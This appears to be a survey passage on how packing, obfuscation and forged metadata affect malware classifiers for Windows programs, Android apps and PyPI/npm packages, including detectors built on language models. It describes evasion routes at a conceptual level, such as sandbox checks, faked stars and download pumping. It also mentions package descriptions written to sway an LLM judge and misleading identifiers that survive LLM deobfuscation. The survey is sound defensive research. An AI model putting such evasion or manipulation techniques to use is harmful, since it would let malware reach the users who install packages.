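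Different packers preserve different traces of the original program. The list of functions that a program imports from outside libraries was useless under three of the nine packers, but gave 89% accuracy under UPX, a popular packer that keeps one import from each library. Accuracy from opcode sequences ranged from chance under three packers to 89% under another. Features from the file header gave more than 90% accuracy under all nine, but not always for the same reason. For example, the size of the program's initialised data, which is recorded in the header, was larger in malware than in benign programs under five packers, smaller under three, and about the same under UPX. A rule that a classifier learns from one packer can therefore give the wrong answer for another.

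The researchers confirmed this by withholding one packer at a time from training. For six of the nine, the classifier still worked fairly well on the withheld packer. For the other three, it flagged 44%, 47% and 83% of benign programs as malicious. When they trained on all nine and tested on packed programs collected from real use, it missed about 42% of the malware. The last result is probably the most relevant to practice, because malware authors often write their own packers.

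Aghakhani and colleagues also built a simple packer that encrypts the entire program. They expected a classifier to do no better than chance on its output, but accuracy was 72.7%, mainly because of file size and entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look). Benign programs in the collection happened to be larger, and encryption does not hide size. Without those two features, accuracy fell to 56.9%, and when the researchers also balanced the data from which they selected byte and string features, it fell to 50%. The two crude file attributes therefore remained useful after encryption when the structured content features did not, but only because of a size difference that an attacker could remove by padding the file.

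Later work found less harm from common packers. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, collected 67,000 malicious programs, 100 from each of 670 malware families, and identified a known packer or similar protection on 22% of them. A family's packing rate had no statistically significant correlation with the accuracy of static detection (the coefficient was 0.015).

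But their classifier relied on different features for packed files. Opcode sequences made up 23% of total feature importance on unpacked files and 8% on packed ones, while short byte sequences rose from 49% to 62%. This fits the earlier finding that packers scramble code but leave recognisable bytes elsewhere in the file.

The zero correlation was measured only on malware, so it can't show whether a classifier treats packing itself as malicious. Such a classifier would easily detect packed malware families, and the resulting mistakes would all be on packed benign software. Dambra and colleagues also acknowledge that their tools may have missed custom packers, so some families counted as unpacked may have been packed.

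### Detecting the disguise instead of the malware

Researchers can easily, by accident, build a dataset that makes detecting obfuscation look like detecting malware. Suppose a fraction a of malicious programs and a fraction b of benign ones are obfuscated, and a classifier flags every obfuscated program. Its true-positive rate is a and its false-positive rate is b, so its Youden's J is a − b. If researchers obfuscate all of their malware and none of their benign software, J is 1, a perfect score, even though the classifier only detects obfuscation.

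Researchers usually split one collection into a training part and a test part, so if the collection has no obfuscated benign programs, neither part does. A classifier can then learn the rule "obfuscated means malicious" from the training part, and the rule will also work on the test part. If only the test part lacks obfuscated benign programs, testing still can't show whether the classifier wrongly flags them.

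In real software, a and b are much closer. Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in about 75% of malware and up to 50% of benign programs in files that a security company had analysed for its customers. At 75% and 50%, J falls from 1 to 0.25. If 1% of programs were malicious, more than 98% of the rule's alarms would be false.

Their experiments reproduced the error. A classifier trained on packed malware and unpacked benign programs had a false-positive rate of 2.6% on new unpacked programs and 23.4% on packed ones. Adding packed benign programs to the training data helps only if both classes share the same packers. When the researchers packed the benign training programs with one group of packers and the malicious ones with another, then swapped the groups for testing, accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.6%. That is far worse than guessing, because the classifier had learned to label programs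 by their packer.

With the packers mixed evenly, the false-positive rate on packed programs fell from 99.8% when none of the benign training programs were packed to 16% when all of them were. The training data also has to include unpacked programs. In a similar experiment with programs from real use, the false-positive rate on unpacked programs rose from 3% to 16% as unpacked programs were removed from the training data.

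Commercial products had the same bias. The researchers packed 613 harmless system programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with a commercial packer and uploaded them to VirusTotal, where more than ten engines flagged 564 of them. Many research datasets take their labels from these engines, so packed benign programs can be labelled as malware, and classifiers trained on those labels can learn the same bias. Molina-Coronado and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling their apps before obfuscating them.

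They also tested obfuscated benign apps alongside obfuscated malware, and criticise earlier studies for obfuscating only the malware or using different tools on the two classes. With obfuscation, the detection rate of a detector using only API functions fell from 92.8% to 85.8%, and its false-positive rate fell from 8.1% to 6.0%. Obfuscation made both kinds of app look slightly more benign, and the model, trained only on unobfuscated apps, had not learned to associate obfuscation with malware. Testing only obfuscated malware would have shown the drop in detection but not whether false alarms had surged.

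### Should a detector keep features that obfuscation can erase?

Two Android detectors from the 2010s handle obfuscation in opposite ways. In one of them, *DroidSieve* (2017), Suarez-Tangil, Dash and colleagues keep fragile features such as API calls and strings, and add features that obfuscation leaves unchanged or even creates. They argue that the fragile features catch unobfuscated malware and that traces of obfuscation help catch the rest, though they accept that these traces can't prove malice on their own.

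*Lightweight, Obfuscation-Resilient Detection and Family Identification of Android Malware* (Garcia, Hammad and Malek, 2016) presents RevealDroid, which does not use strings as features because encryption can hide them. It instead uses counts of Android API calls, the app's use of reflection, and calls made by native code (machine code that an app carries alongside its Java code). It also leaves out features based on the messages that trigger an app's actions. Apps store the names of these messages as strings, and in earlier tests such features caused a classifier to miss up to 27% of encrypted malware.

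RevealDroid leaves out permissions too. Garcia and colleagues rate them as resistant to obfuscation, as the other team does, but reject them because they add too little accuracy. Later accounts sometimes wrongly present this omission as a claim that permissions are fragile.

In DroidSieve, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues compared 1,260 malicious apps with obfuscated versions of the same apps and with 8,041 benign apps. The table gives the share of each group that has each feature.

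| Feature | Benign apps | Original malware | Obfuscated malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to text-message functions | 5.6% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Call that reads the SIM card's serial number | 9.2% | 50.6% | 0.1% |
| Permission to read contacts | 22.9% | 36.3% | 38.8% |
| Permission for precise location | 28.0% | 34.3% | 32.3% |
| Use of reflection | 74.1% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

Obfuscation erased the two function calls, which had been the most informative features in the table, but barely changed the permissions. A detector that gave most of its weight to such calls would rate the obfuscated malware as less suspicious than the average benign app.

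Something similar happened to Drebin's features, which rely heavily on strings such as web addresses. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues trained one classifier on those features and another on DroidSieve's, using the benign apps and the original malware, then tested both on the obfuscated malware. The classifier using DroidSieve's features detected 92.4% of it, and the one using Drebin's detected none. In a test by Garcia and colleagues, a partial reconstruction of Drebin also detected none, while RevealDroid detected 95%.

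When obfuscation removes a classifier's fragile features, its performance depends mainly on whether it has other features to use. DroidSieve's result suggests that a classifier can keep fragile features without failing, provided that sturdier ones also have enough weight. Drebin also used permissions, which are sturdier, but they evidently had too little weight.

RevealDroid detected 98% of unobfuscated malware, compared with 99% for the reconstructed Drebin, so the Drebin features would detect more malware overall only if fewer than about 1% of malicious apps were obfuscated this heavily. But RevealDroid also flagged 12% of benign apps in the test without obfuscation and 28% in the test with it, while the Drebin features flagged almost none. In a store with little malware, those false alarms might be a bigger problem than the malware the Drebin features miss.

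Neither comparison meets the requirement for obfuscated benign software, because both teams deliberately obfuscated only the malware, though some of the benign apps may already have been obfuscated. Garcia and colleagues noticed that MUDFLOW, a rival detector that tracks the movement of sensitive data, did no worse on obfuscated malware than on the originals, and they suspected that it had learned to recognise signs of obfuscation. RevealDroid may have done the same, since it counts reflective calls whose targets it can't resolve. DroidSieve's test has a further weakness, because its malware consisted of obfuscated copies of the apps in the training data.

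DroidSieve's feature rankings strengthen the doubt. When the researchers trained it on obfuscated malware, the most important feature was whether the app was signed with a certificate less than about a day old. This feature had ranked twelfth for the original malware, and its importance score rose from 0.012 to 0.181. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues interpret a fresh certificate as a sign that someone used an automated tool to repackage a benign app with malicious code. But anyone who modifies an Android app has to sign it again, including researchers building a set of obfuscated malware, so the feature may partly reflect how the test data was made.

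Molina-Coronado and colleagues later ran their own test of Drebin and RevealDroid, with obfuscated apps in both classes, and the gap between the two detectors nearly disappeared.

| Detector | Malware detected, clean | Malware detected, obfuscated | Benign apps flagged, clean | Benign apps flagged, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 91.4% | 87.6% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| RevealDroid | 85.6% | 83.2% | 11.7% | 12.0% |

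RevealDroid lost slightly less to obfuscation, as its designers intended, but its performance was lower both with and without obfuscation. Drebin detected nothing in the older tests but almost nine in ten malicious apps in this one. Several differences between the tests could explain this. The older tests used malware that had often gone through several transformations, including encryption, while this one applied a single strategy at a time, so most of Drebin's features survived in any given app. The training data also differed, and one of the older tests used only part of Drebin's feature set.

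Fragile features therefore seem worth keeping when obfuscation is light, but dangerous to depend on when it is heavy. None of the three studies establishes which kind an app store faces. DroidSieve also uses traces of obfuscation as features, and their value is harder to judge. Reflection appeared in 99% of its obfuscated malware, but also in 74% of its benign apps, and nobody ran those benign apps through the same obfuscation tools to see how many DroidSieve would then flag.

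## Can program-content features be made harder to disguise?

Strings and opcodes are easy to disguise because they reflect how the code is written, which an attacker can change without changing what the program does. Developers of detectors have therefore looked for features that depend more on a program's behavior. Ideally, the features would depend only on behavior, but Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding how programs behave, so real extractors approximate this ideal at several levels.

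| Level | What a feature might record about Heron Tab | What can change it while the spying continues |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes and instructions | How often each byte value occurs in its scripts | Almost any rewriting |
| Syntax | How often certain grammatical patterns occur | Restructured or added code |
| Calls | A request to a remote server | A different call with the same effect |
| Sequence of behaviour | Reading a page's address, then sending it to a server | Moving a step outside the code under analysis |
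| Purpose | Collecting browsing histories without telling users | Nothing, in principle, but the judge can be wrong |

Each step up the table ignores more of the program's appearance. It also takes more interpretation, which costs time and can go wrong.

### Instructions and syntax

*Impact of Code Obfuscation on Android Malware Detection* (Bacci, Bartoli and colleagues, 2018) compared detection at the lowest level, using opcodes, with detection using system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file). One detector counted sequences of three opcodes without running the app. The other ran each app on a real phone for up to a minute, with simulated random taps, and counted sequences of three system calls. The researchers used 3,500 benign and 3,500 malicious apps, and applied eight transformations together to every malicious one, including renaming, string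 encoding, call indirection and junk code.

| Detector | Malware in training | Benign apps flagged | Original malware missed | Obfuscated malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opcodes | Original only | 3.7% | 2.6% | 89.8% |
| System calls | Original only | 9.9% | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Opcodes | Original and obfuscated | 6.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| System calls | Original and obfuscated | 10.7% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

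Obfuscation severely degraded the opcode detector's performance but barely affected the system-call detector, because an obfuscated app still makes the same system calls. Adding obfuscated samples to the training data restored the opcode detector's performance. Bacci and colleagues conclude that opcode sequences can capture "the essence of malware" even under obfuscation.

Because the researchers obfuscated only the malware, the retrained detector could instead have succeeded just by recognising marks left by their obfuscation tool. That would explain why it missed even fewer obfuscated apps than original ones. The system-call results may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers recorded ten runs of each app and split them at random between training and testing, so runs of the same app could be in both sets.

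Syntax features ignore spacing, comments and usually names, so reformatting and renaming affect them little. But the extractor has to parse the code first. In *PyFEX*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran Bandit4Mal, a scanner that applies rules to parsed code, on equal numbers of malicious and benign packages from PyPI, the main public registry of reusable Python code. It produced 95 parsing errors on the malicious packages and 39 on the benign ones.

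### System calls and what a sandbox misses

Dynamic analysis has a basic advantage over static analysis because encrypted code has to decrypt itself before it can do anything, and a monitor can then record what it does. In *DySec*, Mehedi, Islam and colleagues (2025) installed 14,271 Python packages, about half of them malicious, on a cluster of small isolated computers. They recorded 36 features of each installation, including system calls, network traffic and the directories it opened. Their classifier was 96.0% accurate and missed 79% fewer malicious packages than static analysis and 82% fewer than metadata analysis.

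The monitor watched each package for only 120 seconds, during and just after installation. That covers most attacks, but Wang and colleagues found that about 19% of the malicious packages they studied had harmful code in functions that run only when the user's own program calls them. Collecting dynamic features is also resource-intensive, which is why *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) leaves them out of its package detector.

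Malware can also hide its malicious behavior while it is being observed. In the collection Wang and colleagues studied, 59% of malicious packages either checked their environment before acting or hid their code behind unusual entry points. Others stopped early because the attacker's server had gone offline. Given logs from an ordinary open-source sandbox, GPT-5 detected 45.2% of the malware, and half of its alarms were false. Because the test set had equal numbers of malicious and benign packages, GPT-5 was flagging both kinds equally often and could not use the logs to tell them apart.

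This is consistent with the 2018 result, because the transformations in that experiment changed only how the code looked, while these packages also controlled when it ran. System calls may be hard to disguise, but a sandbox can record only the ones a package makes while running in it.

### Exploring the paths not taken

PyFEX is a modified Python interpreter designed to trigger such calls. At each conditional branch, it copies the running process and sends one copy down each side, so a sandbox check no longer keeps the code behind it from running. If an operation fails, for example because a server is offline, PyFEX substitutes a placeholder that records where the missing value would have come from and what the program then does with it. The copies merge where the branches rejoin, which kept the average to 44 processes per package instead of an estimated 955. Finally, PyFEX calls any functions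 the program defined but never used.

Calling unused functions increased the number of executed statements by 47%. On packages with evasive checks, forcing both branches exposed an average of 20 more statements and 17 more function calls. On packages that would otherwise have crashed, the placeholders exposed 93 more statements and 71 more calls. PyFEX could also analyse 417 malicious programs that contained only compiled Python, on which the existing package scanners failed entirely.

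For detection, the researchers gave the logs to a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini. It found 99.9% of 2,961 malicious packages, and 99.1% of its alarms were correct. Some of this success may come from how they cleaned the test data. They checked the packages PyFEX appeared to miss and removed 112 that others had wrongly labelled as malicious. The dataset's maintainers confirmed the errors, but checking only apparent misses corrects only the mistakes that counted against PyFEX.

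A live test gives stronger evidence because malware was rare in it. Over 90 days from August 2025, the researchers scanned 50,427 packages from PyPI's update feed. The detector flagged 222, of which 212 were malicious. Nobody knows how many malicious packages it missed, though PyPI removed some account-guessing tools that the detector had classified as benign.

In eight of the ten false alarms, the language model's written reasoning was correct but its verdict contradicted that reasoning. The other two came from forced execution, which follows every branch and so can show behavior that might not otherwise occur. PyFEX ran sample attacks in libraries for security testers, although the attacks would normally run only if a user chose to run them.

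PyFEX takes about 75 seconds per package. It can't reveal an encrypted payload if the key is unavailable, and it doesn't follow what happens inside native code. Wang and colleagues argue that fetching a remote key to decrypt and run hidden code is suspicious in itself.

### Sequences of behaviour

A single function call rarely proves that a package is malicious. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a benign package that encodes images as text with a malicious one that encodes a sensitive system file as text and sends it to an outside server. The two use similar functions but differ in where the data comes from and where it goes. Three rule-based scanners wrongly flagged the benign package.

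Zhang and colleagues built an earlier detector, Cerebro, on this idea. It finds 16 kinds of suspicious behaviour without running the code, then puts them in their likely order of execution. A language model trained on these sequences then classifies the package as malicious or benign. Because the behaviours don't depend on the programming language, one model can cover both PyPI and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In a scan of 923,638 newly published package versions, Cerebro flagged 5,976, of which 1,482 proved malicious, so about three in four alarms were false.

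Guo and colleagues designed their detector, PyGuard, to learn from other detectors' mistakes. They ran four rule-based scanners on 18,137 Python packages and collected the malicious code, along with benign code that the scanners had wrongly flagged. GPT-4.1 described each step of this code in neutral terms, such as "create socket", and three experts merged the descriptions into 327 categories. An algorithm then searched for short sequences of steps that occurred only, or almost only, in either malicious or benign code. It found 304 such patterns, of which 86 occurred only in malicious code and 192 only in benign code.

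To judge a new package, PyGuard turns its code into a sequence of steps and looks for these patterns. If a pattern found only in malicious code matches, PyGuard labels the package malicious even if benign patterns also match. This makes it partly monotone, because an attacker can't reverse that verdict by adding harmless code. But adding harmless code can still help an attacker whose malicious behaviour is missing from the library, since a benign pattern then counts in the package's favour. If the code matches no pattern found only in malicious or only in benign code, GPT-4.1 compares it with the most similar known cases.

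The researchers used four test sets:

- The original set has 4,757 packages withheld from the pattern search.
- The recent set has 2,098 packages, which they collected after the language model's training data ended.
- The obfuscated set has 2,069 packages, both malicious and benign, which they put through one obfuscation tool.
- The npm set has 1,762 JavaScript packages, which PyGuard judged with its Python patterns.

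The table compares PyGuard's accuracy with that of other detectors. A dash means that the researchers reported no result.

| Detector | Basis | Original | Recent | Obfuscated | npm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyGuard | Behaviour patterns and GPT-4.1 | 99.5% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | Reading the code | 96.7% | 87.5% | 68.6% | 96.7% |
| GuardDog | Rules | 94.1% | 83.8% | 89.6% | 94.1% |
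| SocketAI | Two language models | 91.0% | 84.8% | 84.1% | – |
| Cerebro | Behaviour sequences | 89.1% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 87.3% |
| Hercule | Analysis of five kinds of behaviour | 88.8% | 83.0% | 84.3% | – |
| SAP (random forest) | Metadata and code structure | 86.7% | 62.4% | 65.8% | – |
| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 50.0% | 52.6% | 51.0% | 53.8% |
| Bandit4Mal | Syntax rules | 33.4% | 58.5% | 54.8% | – |

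PyGuard raised 2 false alarms and missed 19 malicious packages on the original set. It had 5 false alarms and 49 misses on the recent set, 25 and 10 on the obfuscated set, and 14 and 20 on the npm set. Some of these counts don't fit the stated sizes of the sets. For example, if PyGuard missed 49 malicious packages in the recent set and detected 94.1% of them, the set would contain about 830, but Guo and colleagues list 1,097.

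Working with sequences of behaviour does not guarantee robustness. Cerebro uses them too, and its performance fell by 11 percentage points under obfuscation. Guo and colleagues explain that obfuscation disrupts the text features Cerebro's language model relies on. PyGuard also depends on a language model, which it uses to turn code into steps. When experts checked 500 pieces of code, 92.2% of the sequences were correct, and most of the errors were steps the model had invented. A faulty extractor can undo the benefit of a robust feature, as happened with the PDF detector built on conserved features.

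The results on the original and obfuscated sets probably overstate how well PyGuard would handle new attacks. Attackers often publish the same code in batches, and the 8,543 malicious packages in the pattern search contained only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code. A random split puts copies in both the training and test data, and the obfuscated packages came from the same test data. The recent set is a better guide, and PyGuard missed about 6% of the malware there instead of 1%. Even on the obfuscated set, it flagged about 2.5% of benign packages. If every package were obfuscated and 1% were malicious, about 71% of its alarms would be false.

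All 19 of PyGuard's misses on the original set occurred because the harmful behaviour was outside the code it analyses, not because the behaviour was disguised. Eight packages relied on a separate malicious package, six fetched code from elsewhere when they ran, and five kept the harmful part in files that weren't Python.

### Language models that judge purpose

A language model can skip these intermediate features and judge directly what a program is for, but obfuscation can mislead it. In Guo and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 alone missed only 13 malicious packages but flagged 637 of the 1,019 obfuscated benign ones (63%), evidently because it treated obfuscation as a sign of malice. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, given PyGuard's patterns, flagged only 36 of the same benign packages, so the patterns mattered more than the size of the model.

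A model may also recognise a malicious package because the package was in its training data. Used on its own, GPT-4.1 detected 98.4% of the malware in the original set but 78.8% in the recent one. Memorisation could explain the fall, but so could new kinds of attack. The language-model detector in *MalTotal* (2026) still performed strongly on 260 malicious packages newer than its models. That test included no benign packages, so it can't show whether false alarms changed.

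Results on ordinary code vary widely between models. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 10 malicious and 93 benign packages, using five prompt styles and up to three randomness settings. The models rarely missed malware, but in 51% of the configurations more than half of their alarms were false. GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect on these packages, with an average F1 score of 0.99, but its 63% false-alarm rate on obfuscated benign code shows that a test on 103 short packages can establish little.

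Newer models raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code, but they miss more malicious files when the files are long. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 4,884 JavaScript files from npm packages published between January 2025 and July 2026. Depending on the model and the procedure, the detectors missed between 7.2% and 11.5% of malicious files and flagged at most 0.5% of benign ones. On the 512 longest files, they missed between 28% and 40% of the malicious ones. Many of these misses were files too long for the models to read, which *CASHEWS* counted as passed because a registry could not check them all by hand.

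Obfuscation can expand a one-line program that prints a greeting from 6 tokens (the units of text a model processes) to 790. CASHEWS is a program that reverses common kinds of obfuscation, removes code that seems irrelevant and shortens long strings before a model reads the file. With its strongest setting, the detectors missed 16% to 22% of the malicious long files. But removing code can also remove evidence, and across the whole collection GPT-5.6 Luna's miss rate rose from 7.3% to 8.0% with a single prompt and from 9.5% to 13.1% with a multi-stage procedure. The method therefore suits only long files.

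A model can classify a package correctly on poor evidence. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues note that a model would flag one malicious package for its obvious obfuscation, without determining what the hidden code did. The same reasoning produces false alarms. In their study, a model misclassified one benign package as malicious because it contained encoded code.

A program's appearance can also distort a model's output even when the model analyzes the program correctly. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 cleaned up obfuscated code, it could keep misleading names while correctly explaining the logic in the same response. Those names could mislead a reviewer who relied on the cleaned-up code.

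Some facts about purpose aren't in the code. When Ryan and colleagues asked their models to identify what made each package malicious, the models missed 75% of the cases in which a package's name imitated a popular package's name. To recognise these cases, a model needs information about which packages are popular, such as download counts. Similarly, telling Heron Tab from Otter Log depends on whether users agreed to share their browsing, and a model may need the store listing as well as the code to determine that.

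## When can metadata be faked or inherited?

The store listing and the publisher's record can help tell Heron Tab from Otter Log, but only if a dishonest publisher can't control them. Publishers write some metadata themselves and can put anything in it. Stores and users produce the rest, though a publisher can sometimes buy a good record or take over someone else's.

### Who controls each kind of metadata

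Publishers have almost complete control of free text and can copy a description or homepage link from a legitimate product. Mehedi and colleagues point out that attackers can also falsify a package's maintainer details.

The package name is a partial exception. In a package confusion attack, someone publishes a malicious package whose name resembles a popular one, hoping that developers will install it by mistake. The attacker can choose any name, but an unrelated one would not deceive anybody, so a similar name is a conserved feature of this kind of attack, even though it is only text.

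Permissions are harder to add unnoticed once an extension has users. Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos (2020), in *You've Changed*, note that Chrome asks users to approve an update that needs more permissions than the installed version. A new permission is therefore a useful warning. However, an extension that requested too many permissions at the start never triggers this prompt, so the absence of new permissions does not show that an extension is safe.

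A publisher can easily raise an extension's file count, for example by adding images. Lowering it is harder because they may have to merge or drop files that the code needs.

History and reputation depend least on the publisher. The store records the dates, and other people supply the downloads, ratings, bug reports and stars (public bookmarks on GitHub, a site where developers share code).

### The dispute over package metadata

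*A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2024) compared about 50,000 legitimate packages with 1,000 malicious ones from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. The malicious packages had much sparser metadata. About 37% had no description, nearly half listed no author or maintainer, and nearly 60% declared no dependencies (other packages they need). Only 29.6% linked to a homepage or code repository, compared with 91.4% of the legitimate packages. Popularity probably explains some of this gap, since the researchers chose about 22,000 of the legitimate packages for their wide use.

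A rule that flagged every package without a link would catch 70% of this malware. But if 1% of packages were malicious, about 92% of the alarms would be false, and any attacker could escape the rule by adding a link. A few malicious packages already linked to Google's homepage, a placeholder address, or a real repository that held their own source code. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such features would stop working as soon as attackers knew about them, and they advise against relying heavily on metadata.

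Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuGuard*, accept that attackers can get around metadata checks but argue that the checks still make attacks harder. Their detector, also called ConfuGuard, looks for package confusion. Detectors that look for it by comparing only names raise many false alarms. An earlier study found 640,482 packages with suspicious names but no malware. Jiang and colleagues sampled 626 of them, of which 601 were still available, and judged 77% to be benign. They suspected that the other 23% were stealthy attacks, which start out harmless and add malicious code later.

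ConfuGuard first finds packages with suspicious names, then uses metadata to clear the ones that look benign. Its signs of a benign package include a different purpose from the popular package with a similar name, a well-known maintainer, a licence, contact details and frequent updates. On labelled data, it cleared 391 of 463 benign packages and flagged 386 of 443 confirmed attacks, giving a false-positive rate of about 16% and a false-negative rate of about 13%.

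Jiang and colleagues describe this as a fall in false positives from 77% to 13%, but the two percentages have different denominators. Among the sampled packages with suspicious names, ConfuGuard flagged 72 benign ones and 80 suspected stealthy attacks, so 47% of its alarms were false, which is still a clear improvement on 77%.

It did less well in commercial use. Over three months, a security company's analysts sorted 1,561 of its alerts, confirming 301 as threats and labelling the other 1,260 (81%) as false positives. Those 1,260 include suspected stealthy attacks that the analysts could not confirm, so the true share of false alarms is lower by an unknown amount. The summary of a later version of *ConfuGuard* reports that false positives fell from 80% to 28% and counts 630 confirmed attacks.

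Neither study tested attackers who were trying to pass the checks, although the dispute is partly about such attackers. ConfuGuard is more vulnerable to them than most detectors because it uses metadata to dismiss suspicion. Forged details can therefore clear a package already flagged for its name, rather than just remove one sign of malice. A language model also assesses some of the metadata, and Jiang and colleagues warn that a publisher could write a description designed to influence the model's assessment.

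### Separating easy features from difficult ones

Halder, Bewong and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Package Detection using Metadata Information*, tried to keep the benefits of metadata while depending less on what publishers write. Their npm detector, MeMPtec, classes a feature as difficult to manipulate if it meets either of two criteria:

- Monotonicity means that the value can move in only one direction. Examples are a package's age and the number of other packages that its maintainer has worked on.
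- Restricted control means that the value depends on people other than the publisher. Examples are bug reports, proposed code changes and GitHub stars.

Of MeMPtec's 57 features, 21 meet at least one criterion. The other 36 are easy to manipulate. They include whether a field is filled in, how long it is and whether the package's name contains special characters.

The researchers trained five kinds of model on 3,232 malicious packages and either an equal number of benign ones or ten times as many. The table gives the results for a random forest on the larger set. The first row uses 11 features from earlier studies.

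| Features | False alarms among all alarms | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| Easy to manipulate | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Difficult to manipulate | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Both groups | 0.2% | 0.2% |

To simulate an attack, Halder and colleagues replaced the malicious packages' feature values with random values from benign packages, starting with the most important feature. Accuracy fell steeply for models that used only the easy features or those from earlier studies. The accuracy of a linear model that used both groups fell only from 99.87% to 92.73%, even after they manipulated "100% of the features".

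That last result is hard to explain if the manipulation covered the difficult features. A linear model can't separate two groups whose values for every feature come from the same distributions, so its accuracy on equal numbers of malicious and benign packages should have fallen to about 50%. Presumably the researchers changed only the easy features. If so, the test shows that the difficult features are informative enough to classify packages on their own, but not that they are difficult to change.

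A second test did change the difficult features. Adding 360 days to every time-based value lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.98% to 99.28%, and adding 50 to every count of stars, bug reports and similar activity lowered it to 99.89%. An attacker would therefore gain little from waiting a year or from a small amount of fake activity. Larger increases might lower accuracy further.

Both criteria also assume that the registry is secure and its records are accurate. Halder and colleagues say that metadata would be useless for any purpose without this assumption.

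Like the Chrome metadata, the difficult features may seem more useful in this data than they would be on the day of upload. npm usually removes malicious packages once it finds them, so they have little time to age or collect stars, while the benign packages had stayed on the registry.

### A test with forged fields

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuard*, ran a more explicit forgery test. AgentGuard, their detector for package confusion, finds the popular package that a new one most resembles, then gives 18 features to a random forest. The features fall into five groups:

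- Name similarity measures how closely the package's name resembles popular ones.
- Quality fields record whether the maintainers, repository link, version format and licence look proper, and how many versions exist.
- Context covers the package's popularity and how many other packages have similar names.
- Time covers the package's age and how recently its publisher released or updated it.
- Content compares the package's size, file list, dependencies and code with those of the package it resembles.

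The researchers trained detectors on different combinations of these groups. They then changed only the forgeable quality fields of every malicious package, giving them values that look benign. The two datasets are ConfuDB, which consists of alerts from ConfuGuard's commercial use, and NeupaneDB, which consists mostly of publicly documented attacks. The table shows the share of malicious packages each detector found before and after the forgery.

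| Features used | ConfuDB, clean | ConfuDB, forged | NeupaneDB, clean | NeupaneDB, forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 56% | 56% | 74% | 74% |
| Names, quality | 60% | 41% | 91% | 11% |
| Names, context, time | 53% | 53% | 90% | 90% |
| Names, quality, context, time | 60% | 45% | 91% | 73% |
| Names, context, time, content | 61% | 61% | 92% | 92% |
| All five groups | 64% | 43% | 92% | 85% |

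For the detector that added only quality fields to names, detection on NeupaneDB fell from 91% to 11%. Replacing those fields with context and time features kept detection at 90%, but lowered performance on clean data by one percentage point on NeupaneDB and seven on ConfuDB.

Li, Ma and colleagues argue that content features break this trade-off between accuracy and robustness because they contradict the forged fields. The NeupaneDB results support this claim: adding content features to a detector that already used the other four groups reduced the loss from forgery from 19 points to 7. On ConfuDB, however, adding them increased the loss from 16 points to 20. After the forgery, the full detector found 43% of the malware in ConfuDB, less than the 56% found by the detector that used only names.

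The detector that used content but left out the quality fields performed best under attack on both datasets. On clean data, it did nearly as well as the full detector, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.83 on ConfuDB, and both scored 0.96 on NeupaneDB. These results suggest that dropping the forgeable fields is better than keeping them and relying on content to outweigh them.

The detectors without quality fields were certain to withstand this test, because the researchers changed only those fields and so these detectors received the same input before and after. A test that changed ages or download counts would have lowered other scores in the table. The researchers acknowledge that time features remain vulnerable to "account nurturing", in which an attacker patiently builds up a respectable record. The names-only detector was also unaffected by the test, but its AUC on ConfuDB was 0.58,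 not much better than guessing.

Even for the quality fields, a different forgery might have done more damage. In the full detector, a proper licence and an adequate list of maintainers pushed the score towards "malicious", perhaps because impostors already copy such details. Making those two fields look proper would therefore have worked against the attacker.

Content comparison can also miss attacks. Li, Ma and colleagues assume that an impostor's code differs noticeably from that of the package it imitates, as a small password stealer differs from a large library. They acknowledge that their detector may miss a small malicious addition to an otherwise faithful copy.

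### Bought reputation

Halder and colleagues class stars as difficult to manipulate because other people award them, but some people will do so for money. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He, Yang and colleagues that counted 4.5 million suspected fake stars on GitHub. The count doesn't measure how many of those stars went to malicious projects or how much they would help a project evade a detector. It does show that attackers can pay to change a feature over which they have restricted control, just as they can buy Twitter accounts on the underground forum.

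Download counts are also a weak signal because many downloads are automated. *Download pumping*, by the security company Tenable, explains that registry mirrors, security scanners and analysis bots fetch new versions without anyone choosing to install them. A package with many versions can have a high download count and no real users. Tenable warns that neither the version count nor the download count is a reason to trust a package.

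Inflated download counts can improve a malicious package's score, and they could also exempt it from most of ConfuGuard's comparisons. ConfuGuard treats an npm package with at least 5,000 weekly downloads as a trusted one that attackers might imitate, and then compares it only with packages that have at least ten times as many downloads. Jiang and colleagues recognise the problem and remove a package from the trusted list if an analyst flags it.

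### Honest publishers with no history

A detector that looks for a long record will treat newcomers as suspicious, though most are honest. Suppose 1% of all uploads are malicious, and new accounts submit 90% of the malicious uploads and 20% of the honest ones. About 96% of the uploads from new accounts would then be honest. A store could reasonably inspect uploads from new accounts first, but blocking them all would mostly harm honest developers like the one behind Otter Log.

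Even established products often have little history. Pantelaios and colleagues collected 209,653 Chrome extensions between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 57% had only ever had one version, and about three-quarters had at most one user comment. Features based on ratings or release patterns are therefore blank or nearly blank for most of the store.

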